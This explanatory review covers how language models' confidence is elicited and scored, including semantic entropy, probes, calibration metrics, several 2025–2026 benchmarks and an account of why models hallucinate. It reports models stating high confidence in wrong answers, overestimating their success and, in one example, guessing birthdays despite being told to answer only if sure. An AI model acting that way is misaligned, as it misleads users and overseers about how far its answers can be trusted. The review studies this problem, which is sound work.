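Users who want to know how sure a chatbot is will usually ask it. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to add a confidence such as "61%" or "medium" to its answers to arithmetic problems. The target confidence for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on problems of the same type. This target is rough, and might be low even for 10 × 10 = 100, because most two-digit multiplications are hard for the model. On a new set of problems with several right answers, the trained model did much better than a baseline that gave every answer the same confidence. It did no better than the baseline on a set of multiplication and division problems.

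Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Just Ask for Calibration* that chatbots could state their confidence as a probability without special training. They asked for an answer and a probability in one prompt, then compared this method with sampling ten answers and using the share that agreed as the confidence. For the version of ChatGPT they tested, the stated probabilities were better calibrated than the sampled ones on all three question sets. Asking for several candidate answers, each with its own probability, often improved calibration more, much as people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Asking for a chain of thought first did not help.

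This method is now common for commercial models because it needs only text. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Confidence Bench*, asking fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to choose one of four options and give their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. They caution that the number may partly reflect how a model follows instructions or responds to the prompt's wording. The numbers can also be coarse, and one model gave almost only values near 25% (the chance of guessing right among four options) or from 80% to 100%.

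Steyvers and Peters report that measures based on token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. This is compatible with Tian and colleagues' result, which is mainly about calibration. A model can state percentages that are right on average while its token probabilities better indicate which answers are wrong.

### Agreement across samples

If a chatbot gives a different date each time someone asks when the bridge opened, it is probably guessing. To turn this into a measure, a researcher samples several answers and counts how many agree, but must first decide which answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy for this purpose, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. The method has three steps:

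1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgment.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and compute the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

If P(c) is the total probability of the answers in cluster c, semantic entropy is

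SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where the sum runs over the clusters. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with the capital of France. Suppose the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two gives a cluster with probability 0.9, and the entropy drops to 0.33, which better reflects how little the model varies on the substance.

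When token probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues use the share of samples in each cluster. If six of ten answers give 1931, three give 1954 and one gives 1962, the semantic entropy is 0.90. The entropy is zero if all ten give 1931, even if the bridge opened in 1954, so the method cannot detect an error that the model makes every time.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on thirty combinations of models and question sets. When a random right answer was paired with a random wrong one, semantic entropy indicated more confidence in the right one 79% of the time. The figure was about 69% or 70% for P(True), entropy over exact wordings and a classifier trained on activations. The researchers also adapted semantic entropy to short biographies by splitting each text into separate claims, writing questions that each claim would answer, and sampling new answers to those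 questions.

Semantic entropy can be used to rank answers, but it isn't the probability that an answer is correct, so it must be converted to a probability before anyone can check its calibration. It also depends on temperature. With the probabilities from the bridge example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy from 0.90 to 0.59, even though the model itself is unchanged.

The clustering can go wrong too. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some sampled answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The method put them in different clusters and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several ways of clustering with human judgments, and none matched them exactly. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) drops the test of mutual implication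 and clusters answers by the distance between numerical representations of their meaning.

### Classifiers trained on activations

The remaining method bypasses the model's words. A researcher records the activations at some layer while the model processes a question, notes whether the model then answers correctly, and trains a classifier, often called a probe, to predict one from the other. In the simplest version, if h is the list of activations and w is a list of learned weights, the predicted probability of a correct answer is

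p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·h))

where w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded activations after the model had read a question but before it wrote anything. Linear probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the confidence that the models stated in advance. The information was therefore present before the answer, and the models' own words conveyed less of it.

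Long reasoning makes the signal harder to read. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes on an open model from OpenAI at its high reasoning setting, again using activations from before the answer. A linear probe ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong 64% of the time. A small neural network reading the same activations did so 76% of the time, so part of the signal was still present in a form the linear probe could not capture.

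A probe requires access to the network and a supply of graded answers, and it may learn a pattern that holds only in its training data. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that earlier classifiers of true and false statements failed on negated sentences if trained only on affirmative ones. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids graded answers by training the classifier to predict semantic entropy, which also removes the need to sample many answers each time the probe is used. But like semantic entropy itself, a probe trained this way misses errors that the model makes consistently.

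A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about errors, but not that the model uses that information, since an outsider built the classifier and chose what it should detect.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

However researchers obtain confidence, they score it by comparing it with which answers were correct. Suppose three models each give the same ten answers, six of them correct, and differ only in their confidence:

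- Model A says 90% every time.
- Model B says 60% every time.
- Model C says 90% on five answers, all correct, and 30% on the other five, of which one is correct.

A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) credits the idea to DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983. A perfectly calibrated model has every point on the diagonal. Model A has one point, well below the diagonal at 90% confidence and 60% accuracy, which indicates overconfidence. Model B's point is on the diagonal. Model C has one point slightly above the diagonal, at 90% confidence and 100% accuracy, and one slightly below, at 30% confidence and 20% accuracy.

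Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The sum runs over the bins, n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Model B scores best, with an ECE of 0, compared with 0.10 for Model C and 0.30 for Model A. But Model B's confidence is the same for every answer, so a user cannot use it to find the four errors. Model C is slightly miscalibrated, but a user who checks only its five low-confidence answers will find every mistake.

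ECE also depends on the bins. If all ten of Model C's answers go into one bin, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 60%, and its ECE falls to 0. If every answer has its own bin, Model B's ECE rises from 0 to 0.48. Some researchers use bins of equal width, and others put equal numbers of answers in each bin. Tian and colleagues also square the differences. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that the ranking of particular models can change with the version of ECE, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

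### The Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p(i) − y(i))²

where p(i) is the confidence in answer i, and y(i) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. For Model C, the five correct answers at 90% contribute 5 × 0.01, the correct one at 30% contributes 0.49, and the four wrong ones contribute 4 × 0.09. The total is 0.90, so the score is 0.09.

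The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it actually believes. Suppose a model believes that an answer has a chance q of being correct but reports p. Its expected score, by its own lights, is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest when p = q. Scoring by the absolute difference would instead reward exaggeration. If a model's confidence is 70%, its expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. ECE is not a proper scoring rule either, since a model can get a perfect score by always reporting its average accuracy, as Model B does.

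The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination. When all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, it equals the average squared calibration error, minus the variance of accuracy across bins, plus a(1 − a), where a is overall accuracy. For Model C that is 0.01 − 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.09. Model B has no calibration error and no variation in accuracy across bins, so it scores 0.24.

The a(1 − a) term makes it risky to compare Brier scores between tests of different difficulty. The term is largest when accuracy is 50%, and a model that is nearly always wrong can score well by reporting low confidence. On four-option questions, a model that guesses at random and reports 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.1875, the baseline that ffrench-Constant and colleagues use. That is better than Model B's 0.24, although Model B gets far more answers right.

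AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (W + T/2) / (n₊ × n₋)

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers, W is the number of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, and T is the number of ties. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Model C gives the correct answer higher confidence in 20 of them and ties in the other 4, so it scores (20 + 4/2)/24, or about 0.92. Models A and B tie on every pair, so they score 0.5, the same as chance.

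| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: always 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Model B: always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Model C: 90% or 30% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.92 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving all of Model C's confidences would leave its AUROC unchanged but make its calibration much worse. Kadavath and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they applied P(IK), trained only on trivia, to arithmetic. Its scores separated the problems the model could solve from those it couldn't, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its Brier score was a poor 0.19. Training on arithmetic and other tasks as well raised the AUROC to 0.99 and cut the Brier score to 0.04.

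Errors may be easier to spot on some tasks than on others. Liu and colleagues describe a measure from psychology, the M-ratio, that accounts for this by dividing a score for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by a score for performance on the task.

All these scores also depend on which answers are marked correct. Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to judge whether an answer matched the reference, because "the USA" and "America" should both count. If the judge or the reference is wrong, justified confidence will look like overconfidence.

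### Risk and coverage

Many applications let a model abstain by declining to answer or passing the question to a person. The usual procedure is to keep only answers whose confidence meets a set threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the model still answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

At full coverage, all three models have a risk of 40%. If Model C drops its five low-confidence answers, its coverage falls to 50% and its risk falls to zero. If it keeps three of the five, chosen at random, its coverage is 80% and its expected risk is 30%. Models A and B have no basis for choosing which answers to drop, so their expected risk is 40% at any coverage.

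Some researchers plot accuracy instead of risk and report the area under that curve, where higher is better. Tian and colleagues reported both this area and ECE, and the two measures often gave different results. When ChatGPT answered science exam questions by giving four candidate answers with percentages, its ECE was 0.065, compared with 0.256 when confidence was measured by agreement across samples. The areas were almost the same, at 0.763 and 0.752. For an early version of Claude on trivia questions, stated percentages had a lower ECE than agreement across samples (0.049 against 0.074) but a smaller area (0.839 against 0.915). Accuracy also affects the area, so part of the gap in area may come from the sampling method picking the most common of ten answers.

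If researchers leave out refusals, a model that refuses the hardest questions will look better calibrated than it is. So ffrench-Constant and colleagues score a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence.

Calibration matters again when someone has to set the threshold before knowing which answers are right. Suppose a council will publish answers about its bridges only if they have at least a 90% chance of being correct. If it trusts the models' stated confidence, it will publish all ten of Model A's answers, including four errors, and none of Model B's. It will publish five of Model C's answers, all correct.

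## How well do current models know when they are right?

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that the largest models they tested were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. A year later OpenAI reported that post-training had made GPT-4's calibration worse. Since then many studies have asked post-trained chatbots to state their confidence as a percentage, and the results vary widely, even for a single model. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether portraits were real, its average confidence was within a percentage point of its accuracy. When a version of the same model picked 87 unsolved mathematical problems to attempt, its estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of them, but it solved nine.

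### Answering questions

ConfidenceBench, the test that ffrench-Constant and colleagues built, has 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that models cannot train on them. There are fifty questions of each of four types:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over
- calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong answer
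- questions about a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel
- "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day

Each of the fifteen models answered every question three times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the baseline for random guessing.

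Two models therefore beat the volunteer, but their confidence wasn't necessarily more informative, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had given that percentage as its confidence on every question, their scores would have been about 0.143 and 0.208. By varying confidence from question to question, the volunteer cut that score by about half and Gemini by a little over a quarter. On this measure the volunteer was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though one person is a very small sample.

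ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. The top of their ranking is weak evidence for this, since the two leading scores are the same to three decimal places. The bottom is better evidence, because several models there answered a reasonable share of questions correctly and still scored worse than random guessing.

Larger models had better (lower) Brier scores than smaller ones from the same generation. More reasoning also helped, up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model among Google's most recent in the test, came last with 0.367, behind Google's previous generation.

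On the unknowable questions, the better models usually reported 25% confidence, as they should if they are guessing, but they were right more often than that. The wrong options may have contained clues to the answer, although the volunteer got only 28% of these questions right.

Questions about long documents produced larger gaps. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models on 41 questions about an invented investment firm's files, including credit memos, committee minutes and market notices. The models could search the files with software tools. Each model tried each question three times with only the documents needed for the answer and three times with all the files.

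When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in each of its 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were correct. The confidence of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was much closer to its accuracy, averaging about 92% when 89.4% of its answers were correct. With the whole folder, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence stayed at about 98% while its accuracy fell to 79%. Fable 5's confidence was about 88%, and 81% of the answers for which it stated a confidence were correct.

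Fable 5's low confidence ratings were also more useful as warnings. When it had to search the whole folder, it gave six answers a confidence below 60%, and five of them were wrong. But it was overconfident in the 80% to 89% range, where only 65% of its 26 answers were right.

Some of the apparent overconfidence comes from the grading, but probably not most of it. Sánchez, of the company Toryx, audited the automatic grader and found that it marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where the reference was "$8.4 million". Two of the 41 questions were also defective. A more permissive version of the grader accepted 46 more answers across all six models and both conditions, or about four per model in each condition. GPT-5.6 Sol had 21 answers marked wrong in the easier condition, and about 19 of them would have to be grading mistakes for its confidence to be justified.

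The grading affects another of Sánchez's figures more. Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the harder condition had a stated confidence of 80% or more, but a provisional regrading lowers this to about 50%.

### Recognizing portraits and authors

*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nineteen models on 198 portraits. One third were photographs, and the rest were versions of those photographs made by two AI image generators. For each portrait, the model answered "real" or "AI", gave a confidence from 0 to 100 and wrote a one-sentence reason. Kim and colleagues tested fourteen models in June 2026 and five newly released ones about four weeks later.

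Most of the June models were overconfident. The worst was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with an average confidence of 87.5% and an accuracy of 58.3%. For most of them, average confidence also differed by no more than two points between right and wrong answers. The July models did better on both counts. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was only 0.1 points above its accuracy, and Fable 5's was 5.7 points below. Both were also more confident when they were right, by 8.5 and 9.3 points respectively. Their Brier scores of 0.073 and 0.070 were better than the best June score of 0.098 (lower is better).

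This is real progress, but a few details make it less impressive than it looks:

- The June group included older and cheaper models such as Llama 4 Maverick, so the contrast does not measure four weeks of progress.
- The accuracies give photographs and AI portraits equal weight, although there were twice as many AI portraits. Measured against the plain share of portraits that each model judged correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol was about 2 points overconfident and Fable 5 about 10 points underconfident.
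- Each model saw four labelled examples first, and with a different set of examples GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy dropped to 84.5%. A gap of 0.1 points on one run is therefore partly luck.
- A difference of 8.5 points between right and wrong answers is still small. It implies that GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers had an average confidence of about 85%.

A model's average confidence can also be reasonable when most of its errors are of one kind. Fable 5 identified every AI portrait but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. GPT-5.6 Sol was biased towards answering "real". Kim and colleagues write that models have not overtaken people in "calibration", by which they mean the balance between the two verdicts, which was almost even for people. The models' written reasons didn't help identify doubtful answers either, because the 3,738 reasons contained essentially no expressions of uncertainty.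 By contrast, 49% of the people in an earlier study with the same portraits said they had relied partly on feeling or intuition.

On a harder recognition task, the strongest models are underconfident. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. The texts included fiction, scientific papers, peer reviews and Reddit comments. On the publicly available texts, Claude Fable 5.2 reported an average confidence of 17% but named the right author 27% of the time.

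These percentages were too low, but they separated right answers from wrong ones very well. Fable 5.2 gave about a quarter of its answers a confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were correct. If these figures all describe the same texts, only about 7% of its other answers were correct. Someone trying to identify anonymous writers could keep only the answers with at least 25% confidence and usually be right, which is one reason Desai and colleagues regard the result as a threat to anonymity.

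Other models made confident mistakes more often than Fable 5.2, which gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers. The figure was 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, 3.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for V4.1 Flash from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's model had the highest average confidence of the five tested and performed very poorly on every set of texts.

Models could also predict their success before seeing a text. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a person's name or username and asked how well it knew that person. It later identified the writer of 92% of stories and 78% of public peer reviews by people it said it knew well, but of fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it did not know at all. This self-knowledge is useful, but it need not involve privileged access, because an outsider could also guess that a model will recognize a bestselling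 novelist more easily than an unknown one.

### Reading medical images

In medicine, a model that recognizes its likely errors can pass those cases to a doctor. RadLE 2.0 ("Radiology's Last Exam") tests whether models can recognize those errors. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, researchers at Ashoka University in India gave 200 cases to sixteen models and compared the models with a panel of radiologists. Each model had to rate its confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know".

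A correct diagnosis with high confidence earned full points, a wrong one with high confidence lost as many points, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro made the most correct diagnoses of any model, nearly as many as the radiologists, but did not score highest once confidence counted. The researchers report that several models would have done much better by abstaining more often. Open-weight models and models built for medicine attempted nearly every case, and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

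The main RadLE score does not measure calibration in the strict sense. Suppose that each confidence level has a stake of k points, which a model wins if it is right and loses if it is wrong. A model that believes it has a probability p of being right then expects to score

kp − k(1 − p) = k(2p − 1)

If p is above one half, the expected score is highest when k is as large as possible. So a model that is 60% sure should claim the highest confidence, and one that is 40% sure should say "I don't know". If the lower confidence levels work in this way, the score rewards a model for recognizing which diagnoses are more likely right than wrong, but not for distinguishing 60% from 95%. The score also depends heavily on how many diagnoses are correct, so the gap of about 230 points between the radiologists and Fable 5 is not all due to confidence.

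Accuracy in this field has risen quickly. On the first version of the test, released by the same laboratory in September 2025, the best model got about 30% of the cases right. By November, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for fully qualified radiologists. These figures count only correct diagnoses and do not account for confidence.

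A developer can also reduce a model's errors by making it abstain more often. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved Muse Spark 1.1's hallucination rate this way. It also reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 has more knowledge than its predecessor but hallucinates more, because it is also more confident in its wrong answers. A lower hallucination rate alone does not show better self-knowledge, since a model can achieve it by refusing questions at random. There is some evidence that Muse Spark 1.1 has better judgment, because it was also the best model in RadLE 2.0 at handing over the cases that a radiologist should see.

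### Predicting success before an attempt

Most of the confidence ratings discussed so far were given with an answer. Estimating the chance of success before starting is more useful when failure has serious consequences, because the model can then decline the task or ask for help. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested these advance estimates on programming in three experiments.

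In the first experiment, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks, and then attempted the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models from OpenAI and Meta were no better at this than older and smaller ones, while Anthropic's Claude models improved with general capability. Barkan and colleagues had to turn off the models' reasoning, because a model that reasons first could solve the task before giving its estimate. Turning it off may have made the estimates worse than they would be in normal use.

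The second experiment added a penalty for failure. A model was offered nine tasks, one after another, and could accept or decline each. It earned $1 if it completed an accepted task and lost $1 if it failed. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. They repeated this with 512 sequences of offers, and the model could see the results of its earlier attempts.

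Every model remained overconfident, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and continued to earn about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates a little and accepted far fewer offers, and its profits rose, but it did not get better at telling which tasks it could do. All the models made approximately rational choices given their own estimates, so the poor results came mainly from estimates that were too high.

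In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in software projects, and had them update their estimates after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. At first, their confidence rose faster on the tasks they would eventually solve than on those they would fail, which helped them distinguish the two, but their confidence on the failed tasks later caught up. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

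The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and more recent ones may do better. But overconfidence about hard problems has not disappeared. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. The model estimated its chance of settling each one, then worked on them for almost three weeks. Khaitan and colleagues excluded thirteen, mainly because someone had already solved them or because the statement was faulty. The model had wrongly listed five solved problems as open.

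Of the remaining 87 conjectures, the model settled nine, or 10.3%, compared with an average estimate of 61.7%. Success became more common as the estimates rose, except that it failed on the single conjecture to which it gave 90%:

| Estimated chance of success | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. Its AUROC was 0.714, which is above chance, so a mathematician could still use the estimates to decide which conjectures to try first. Of the 17 conjectures with estimates of at least 75%, four succeeded (24%), compared with 7% of the others. Those 17 estimates were too high to rely on when planning a research project.

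There were only nine successes, and they were not independent. One argument settled two linked problems and another settled three, so the AUROC could easily have been quite different. The model also chose its own problems, and a model that searches many open conjectures for ones it can probably solve will tend to pick those whose difficulty it underestimates. The result therefore shows that its estimates of 50% and above were far too high, but not how it would rate a random conjecture. It might correctly give most of them a very low chance.

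Khaitan and colleagues also describe how the estimates went wrong. The model often found a plausible way to reduce a conjecture to a simpler statement and treated this as nearly a proof. In the case to which it gave 90%, it could not prove the set of inequalities that remained.

### What depends on the model and what on the task?

Two of the models appear in several of these studies, so we can compare the same model's results on different tasks. Sánchez also gave five of the six models a quiz on reading values from pictures of charts. The table shows these results alongside those for portraits and documents.

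| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol: confidence | GPT-5.6 Sol: accuracy | Fable 5: confidence | Fable 5: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Portraits | 92.9% | 92.8% | 82.9% | 88.6% |
| Documents, relevant files only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Documents, whole folder | 97.7% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 80.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 18 points lower on the questions about the whole folder than on the chart quiz, but its average confidence was only 0.2 points lower. Fable 5's accuracy was 17 points lower and its confidence 1 point lower. GPT-5.6 Sol was well calibrated on the charts mainly because they were easy for it. Fable 5 looks well calibrated on the documents partly because its usual confidence, a little under 90%, is close to its accuracy there. Good calibration on one task is therefore no reason to expect it on a harder one.

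Models lower their confidence when a question is obviously hard. Most of the better ones reported 25% on the unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench, and Fable 5.2 averaged 17% when it had to name an author from a single text. Models seem much worse at allowing for difficulties that appear only during the work, such as evidence spread across a large folder, a software fix that does not quite work or a gap in a proof. None of the studies set out to test this explanation, but it fits the results from Sánchez, Barkan and Khaitan.

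Part of the variation depends on the model. Within a family, larger models usually had better Brier scores in ConfidenceBench, and the newest models had the best scores for portraits. Some of the improvement in these scores reflects higher accuracy. In Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, which measured discrimination separately, discrimination improved with capability only among the Claude models.

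Claude models also tend to state lower confidence than competitors' models. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in ConfidenceBench, and Fable 5 was underconfident about portraits and charts. But the Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident about software, and Claude Opus 4.8 was overconfident about portraits, calling 87% of them AI-generated. Knowing who developed a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on the task in question.

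### Are people any better?

People are overconfident too, so a model's overconfidence doesn't show that it lacks an ability people have. Barkan and colleagues cite an experiment with trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better. They also cite evidence that most people are poorly calibrated, while a small minority are quite good. Khaitan and colleagues point out that mathematicians often spend years on problems they never solve.

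Models compare less favourably with experts. The radiologists beat every model on RadLE 2.0, probably in part because they knew when to abstain. The document questions and the conjectures have no similar expert comparison.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared eighteen models with twelve engineers, twelve doctoral students and twelve high-school students. The best model slightly exceeded the human average overall, but most models fell well short of people in metacognition. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the finding may be out of date. Only one of the three parts of the metacognition score compares confidence with accuracy. In another, the model lists the conditions it used to solve a problem, and in the third it fills in a questionnaire rating its own habits of thought.

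A separate part of the test measures whether a model knows the limits of its knowledge. After answering a question, the model says whether it knew how to solve it, and it gets a point for "yes" after a right answer or "no" after a wrong one. The score depends heavily on how hard the questions are. A model that can answer only 20% of them would score 80% by always saying "no", even if it couldn't tell which ones it had got right. A person who got half of them right and correctly judged three out of four of their own answers would score 75%, although that person's judgments would be far more useful.

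## Why do models answer when they do not know, and can training change that?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The different dates suggest that the model was guessing despite the instruction. Kalai and colleagues explain such answers in two stages. Pretraining makes errors on rare facts almost unavoidable in a base model, and the way developers grade models afterwards rewards guessing more than admitting ignorance.

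### Why pretraining produces errors on rare facts

A base model learns to imitate its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if the text contains none. The proof links writing true statements to the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. Any base model can serve as a judge: compute the probability it gives to a statement, and label the statement true if that probability is above a cutoff. If the resulting judge makes many mistakes, the model must also write many falsehoods:

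err ≥ 2 × err(judge) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are false, and err(judge) is the judge's error rate on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible true and false statements. |V|/|E| is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates.

The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration, the gap between how often the model's own outputs have a probability above the cutoff and how often real training text does. Training pushes δ towards zero because a model with a gap could reduce its training loss by scaling those probabilities up or down. This calibration concerns the probabilities the model assigns to texts, not the percentages a chatbot states, and it is a weaker condition than a low expected calibration error.

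Spelling follows patterns that can be learned, but no pattern connects a person's name to a birthday, so the model has to have seen the fact. Alan Turing found that the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. A calibrated base model will still name dates about as often as its training text does, and for these people it will nearly always be wrong. After allowances for chance, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of about 18% in this example.

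Research on actual models fits this prediction. *PhantomBench* (2026) calls it well established that models invent more about concepts that are rarer in their training data. It also reports that models treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones.

Some other errors come from how models read text. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The correct answer is one, but the model reads tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 answered correctly by spelling out the word. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

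A finished product could still avoid errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could teach a language model to abstain in a similar way, so we need a further explanation for why models still guess.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

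Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right, even 1 in 365, therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting ignorance, but such a response may still score lower than a passable answer with an invented detail.

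They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer held at 60% then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, while ordinary grading gives it +0.6.

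| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Some human examinations, including India's JEE, have used penalties of this kind. The threshold should be stated because otherwise a cautious model and a bold one follow different rules about when to answer. Stating it also lets evaluators test a model without asking for its confidence as a percentage. They can ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether, as the threshold rises, the model answers fewer questions and a larger share of its answers are correct. Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, because they doubt that a few separate hallucination tests can outweigh all the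 others.

### Objections to the incentive account

The paper shows that guessing is the best policy under ordinary grading, but this is not evidence that benchmarks cause models to guess, because a developer can grade answers differently in training than a public leaderboard does. The argument is stronger when the training reward itself scores answers only as right or wrong, and experiments on that kind of training partly support it.

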